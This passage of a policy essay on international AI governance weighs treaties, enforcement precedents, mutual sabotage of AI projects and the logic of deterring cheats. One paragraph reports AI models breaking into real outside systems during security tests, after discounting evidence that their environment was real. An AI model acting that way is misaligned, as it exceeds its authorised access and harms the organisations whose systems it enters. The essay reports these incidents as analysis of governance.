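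A rule that humans must approve major attacks is worth having, but both armies give up little by accepting it, since few generals want to let software run a war. The rule also leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. It is the kind of shallow agreement that Downs and colleagues would expect governments to keep. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

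On the same day, however, Trump told the leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Three days earlier, his government had tightened its chip controls. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought both sides would rather make progress on farm trade first because it is easier and might build trust. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

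### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to get further with a larger group. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

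The G20 is a sensible place to try, because it includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, and none of them would join as a second-class member. The NPT also began with a smaller country, Ireland, but its idea became a treaty only after both superpowers decided they wanted one. Burnham doesn't have anything like that support yet.

The compact as Burnham describes it does not limit what anyone may build, so it is closer to rules of conduct than to either the NPT or a ban. Its provisions on disclosure and independent checks could still be useful, because a government that has to report incidents and let outsiders test its companies' models would find it harder to hide how dangerous those models are. Over time, this could change which table leaders believe in. Without the United States, though, the compact would not cover most of the leading laboratories.

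### What the companies want

Zaidi and Dafoe expect the companies that build advanced AI to keep developing it whatever governments do. A company that holds back loses customers this year and investors who were promised growth, whereas a government loses a possible future advantage. Companies can also lobby, and their warnings about falling behind China are useful to them whether or not the warnings are true.

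Some of their interests weigh against racing. Rival companies are in much the same position as A and B in the first table. Each may fear an accident but would fall behind if it slowed down alone, so a rule that binds all of them could leave them all better off. This is a good reason to take executives seriously when they ask for international limits, even though those limits would also keep out new competitors.

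Vaynman and Volpe's proposal relies on such motives. They think ordinary arms control is hopeless for AI because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. They propose instead an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, whose members would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware or under distinct safety protocols. Companies would join because governments might pay more for approved products, shut out companies that didn't join, and help with the cost of complying.

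Companies have backed international limits before. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported restricting them, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes. A company that gave up superintelligence would have nothing comparable to sell, except perhaps the less advanced models it already has. The cartel avoids this problem by not restricting the race to build more capable systems, so it would do little for people whose main fear is superintelligence.

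### Have the break-ins frightened anyone?

BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints a passage in which Zaidi and Dafoe describe two conditions that make radical proposals politically possible: the technology must be spectacularly disruptive, and there must be a sense of rupture or crisis in world politics. In 1945 the bomb and the end of the war met both conditions. The closest AI has come to such a shock is the series of break-ins during 2026.

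The attack on Hugging Face was one of several. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

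Diplomacy sped up afterwards. The 22-country declaration and the incident channel, which is meant for this sort of event, both came in September, within weeks of several of these disclosures. But this is still weak evidence of shared alarm. Washington and Beijing had already agreed in May to improve communication about AI risks, before most of the break-ins became public, and neither has offered to slow its AI development. The incidents also did little visible harm, and a company can describe each as a testing mistake that engineers have since fixed.

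Officials can also draw the opposite lesson from such incidents. Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Leaders who see a model that breaks into computers as a weapon have a reason to build a better one, which moves them towards the first table. They have a reason for restraint only if they see it as a machine that its makers failed to control. The 2026 cases fit the second description better, because the developers had not meant their models to attack anyone. But a foreign government that finds an intruder in its network can't easily know what the developers intended.

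Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for reporting incidents, one country could mistake another's technical failure for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Suppose a Chinese model under test had entered an American health database instead of an Australian one. American officials would have had to decide whether Beijing was attacking them, and Chinese officials would have had to admit that a Chinese company had lost control of its system. The two governments have agreed to have a line for discussing such incidents but have not said publicly who would answer it.

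## Could violators be stopped, and is a leaky agreement better than none?

The channel Washington and Beijing have agreed on is meant for accidents. If a government broke an AI agreement on purpose, the others would have to make it stop. The NPT has no clause on how to stop a violator. Its enforcement depends on the IAEA, the UN Security Council and what individual countries decide to do on their own.

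The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a country is keeping its safeguards agreement. No member has a veto, and the Board can report a violator to the UN Security Council. The Council can order the country to stop, impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, or authorise force. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a decision, and these are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. Each of them can therefore block action against itself or an ally.

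The Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011 over a secret reactor, but the Council did nothing because Russia and China opposed action. After North Korea left the treaty in 2003, the Council did not impose broad sanctions until the country had tested a bomb. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

The Council tried harder with Iran. It passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, four of which imposed sanctions, but Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. American and European restrictions on its oil trade hurt more, and in 2015 Iran agreed to enrich no further than 3.67 percent, ship out most of its enriched uranium and accept closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. If a party to the deal complained, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia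 could not use its veto to protect Iran.

An AI agreement could copy that rule, but it wouldn't have saved the Iran deal. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran within the limits, and Iran started exceeding them a year later. Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions in September 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran.

### Osirak, Syria and Iran

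On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq belonged to the NPT and the reactor was under safeguards, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991. He might have done so anyway, but the raid at least gave him a reason to hide the work.

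Israel's attack on Syria went better. On 6 September 2007 it bombed a building in the eastern desert that, according to American intelligence, contained a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Israel didn't admit the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's government not to retaliate. Syria denied having a reactor and bulldozed the site. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried again. It had depended on foreign help for its only reactor and couldn't easily build another.

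Iran had several plants and its own centrifuge industry. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. Alvira notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026) that this was the first such finding against Iran in nearly two decades. Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States hit three sites on 22 June. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate that the strikes destroyed nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

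The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Iran has already done most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges that this stock probably survived. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, but they have not seen it since before the attacks. In September 2025 Iran agreed on terms for the inspectors' return, but it cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution about its programme.

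The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American–Iranian talks in Geneva. One of their main stated aims was to destroy Iran's nuclear programme, yet the IAEA's findings in June had barely changed since before the war (The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*). A ceasefire followed in April. Under a memorandum in June, Iran was to at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States was to waive sanctions (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). The two governments missed their August deadline for a final agreement. In an interview reported on 6 December, Iran's foreign minister said his country was ready for either talks or another war (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)).

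Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence what remains of the programme. Iranian officials say they have stopped enriching uranium. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, as Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 bombing began, and inspectors were due there the following morning. They still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild.

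Perry World House concludes that the attempt to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate an end to its nuclear programme has not succeeded so far. That seems right, though Iran can enrich far less than it could in May 2025. The attacks delayed the programme, but inspectors lost track of enough uranium for about ten bombs.

### Bombing a data centre

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the 2025 strike on Iran as a precedent for using force against a secret AI project, but they hope nobody would have to. In their example on the If Anyone Builds It website, six powers, including the United States, China and Russia, announce that they will treat any attempt at superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Even a leader who thought the danger was imaginary would hesitate to defy all six.

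That is believable for most countries, because large data centres are easy targets. On 1 March 2026, during the war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size. Two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the Emirates went offline. Iran did this with fairly cheap weapons and a much weaker military than America's.

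But Yudkowsky's example of a violator is North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when Israel or the United States bombed them, so those strikes are weak evidence of how North Korea would respond to one. They are even weaker evidence of what would happen after a strike on the United States or China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

Even if a strike destroyed the building, the developers could continue from a copy of the weights kept elsewhere once they had enough chips. Similarly, the attackers could not be sure of destroying Iran's uranium, and weights are much easier to hide.

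The chips would be harder to replace. A country that imports them is in roughly Syria's position, since the exporters could refuse to sell it more. China has its own chip industry, so a strike there would delay it, but it could start again.

### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state seemed about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI, rival powers would sabotage its project to protect themselves rather than wait for a treaty. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". A government would start with spying and quiet tampering with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombs. To limit escalation, they want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals verify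 some of what they are doing.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is slightly misleading, because MAIM works by wrecking a project before it succeeds rather than by threatening revenge after an attack, as mutual assured destruction does. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who did it.

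*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and damage it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. A government that can't see its rival's progress may attack too early or too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM. They are right about the source of the danger, but their plan still needs governments to judge correctly when to attack.

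They would treat fully automated AI development, in which AI systems design their successors, as the clearest reason for sabotage. David Abecassis, who worked on the MIRI draft, objects that such a process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years. Even so, a rival would have to find out that the work had become fully automated, and the data centre would look much the same from outside as it had before.

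The game-theory essay *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Taken literally, this goes too far, because any game with finitely many players and choices has such an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. But the equilibrium could easily be one in which both sides race, hide and sometimes attack.

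*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a more serious objection, that mutual sabotage restrains governments only if the important ones already believe in the threat. If Chinese leaders don't think their data centres are at risk, they won't slow down, and an American attack will look like unprovoked aggression. The paper also predicts that any such stand-off will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what each side can hide. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that it could hold for some years while governments build a verification system.

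Iran let inspectors see less after the sabotage, which doesn't support Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that sabotage will push rivals towards openness. It may still do so if openness protects them from further attack, but a country that has just lost a data centre will want strong evidence of that protection.

### When does cheating pay?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different difficulty. A state that gives in to the threat loses its superintelligence project, which is all it would lose if it defied the threat and its rivals destroyed the project, so it might as well defy the threat.

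A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses *C* if others catch and punish it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pC* on average. That is negative, and a government that follows the odds will comply, when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *C*).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, the chance of being caught has to exceed 50 percent to deter a cheat. If the penalty is four times the gain, 20 percent is enough. In the RAND case, the penalty is little more than the money already spent. With a gain of 360 and a penalty of 4, deterrence would require a 99 percent chance of being caught.

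An agreement must not only catch violators but also stop or punish them in time. Suppose inspectors would find a secret project nine times in ten, but governments would agree to act on only half of the discoveries. The chance that a violator is caught and punished is then 45 percent, which is too low to deter cheating even if the penalty equals the gain. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto any UN punishment, so deterring it depends on what its rivals would do.

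The same condition implies that a complete ban is much harder to enforce than a limit. The table compares two cases in which a country secretly builds 800 nuclear warheads. In the first, the country and its rival are each allowed 1,000, and in the second, both have promised to have none. The country gains far more in the second case because its rival has no warheads to retaliate with. The scores are invented, but the percentages are calculated from them.

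| What the cheat does | Gain | Penalty | Chance of being caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes from 1,000 warheads to 1,800 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Goes from none to 800, with the same penalty | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| Goes from none to 800, with a much larger penalty | 360 | 360 | 50% |

North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from invasion but haven't enabled it to take over South Korea, partly because the United States has nuclear weapons too. This is one reason the non-proliferation regime has survived a few failures.

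Critics put a ban on superintelligence in the second row of the table. Whether it belongs there depends partly on which models and chips the other countries keep. The MIRI draft would let them keep using existing ones under inspection. If they discovered a secret project, they could start training again fairly quickly, so the cheat's advantage might last only months. A stricter agreement that scrapped the chips would make cheating harder to begin but more valuable to anyone who managed it. None of this helps if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage within weeks.

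The formula assumes that a country is safe if it complies. If a government instead expects to lose *B* even when it complies, because a rival will cheat or attack it anyway, the chance of being caught has to exceed (*G* + *B*) / (*G* + *C*) to deter it. With *G* and *C* both at 40, a *B* of 20 raises the requirement from 50 to 75 percent. If *B* is as large as *C*, even certain detection won't deter the government, because it expects to lose as much by complying as by being caught. Bombing a country two days after negotiating with it raises *B* for every government watching. Enforcers therefore have to convince other governments that complying will protect them, in addition to convincing them that cheating will hurt them.

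### A leaky agreement

No agreement on AI would catch every violator. Some people conclude that an imperfect one would be worse than none, because careful companies and law-abiding governments would stop while the least scrupulous carried on in secret and took the lead. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons on a huge scale while the United States kept it. On this view, the people most likely to build superintelligence under a leaky treaty are those everyone else would least want to have it, and they might use it to impose a dictatorship if they kept control of it.

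Others think that even a leaky agreement would slow everybody down. A violator would have to work with fewer chips and fewer researchers, and would spend money on hiding. Researchers could use the extra years to learn how to control superintelligence before anyone built it, and the treaty would only need to last until they had done so.

Both can be right in different circumstances. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent without a treaty. If a treaty holds, research during the delay cuts the chance to 5 percent. If a violator gets to superintelligence first, the chance is 20 percent, because it worked in a hurry and in secret. The treaty then lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of a violator succeeding is below one in three. In general, this threshold is the reduction in risk if the treaty holds, here 5 points, divided by how much higher the risk is if a violator succeeds than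 if the treaty holds, here 15 points.

| No treaty | Treaty holds | Violator succeeds | Treaty helps if the chance of a violator succeeding is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 89% |

These numbers are guesses, but they show what each side has to assume. The case against a leaky treaty depends on violators being much more dangerous than today's leading companies, as in the second row, or on the delay achieving very little, as in the third. If violators would be no more dangerous than the companies already racing, any useful delay is worth having, however many violators there are.

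This is why Yudkowsky can accept a leaky treaty more easily than his strict standard suggests. He thinks a superintelligence from any current developer would kill everyone, which is roughly the assumption in the fourth row, so a violator could hardly make things worse. A leak would still mean failure, but later than he expects without a treaty. Someone who puts the risk from a careful American company at 10 percent and fears a Russian or Chinese dictatorship with superintelligence is closer to the second row, and has good reason to refuse the same treaty.

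The number of violators matters because each one raises the chance that at least one will succeed. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding before the treaty ends, independently of the others. In the first row, the treaty can tolerate seven violators, who together have about a 30 percent chance, but not eight, who have about 34 percent. In the second row, the limit is two. Supporters must therefore assume that violators will be few or unlikely to succeed, and that inspectors and chip controls will keep them so as training gets cheaper.

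They also have to assume that researchers will use the time well. A two-year delay might not be enough for a problem that Scher and colleagues think could take decades to solve. Some safety research may also bring superintelligence closer. For example, training models on answers that people prefer began partly as a way to make AI do what users want, and it helped turn language models into a huge business. Critics have to assume that the years would be wasted, or that researchers would learn as much while racing.

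The danger of a violation depends heavily on who the violator is. If the United States and China both stopped, most other countries would start well behind and short of chips. They would need a few years to catch up, and the two powers could cut off their supplies or, as a last resort, attack. A secret project inside the United States or China would begin with the world's best models, researchers and chips, and nobody could safely bomb it. A treaty with gaps could therefore work tolerably well against third countries and still be reckless if the two leading powers had no good way of checking each other.

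The rules for leaving would then matter. An honest government that caught the other power cheating, and could not get the treaty's council to act, would want to resume its own work at once. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice and has a rule about giving up chips. These terms would discourage anyone from leaving in order to race, but they would also put the honest side a year or more behind a cheat that had never stopped.
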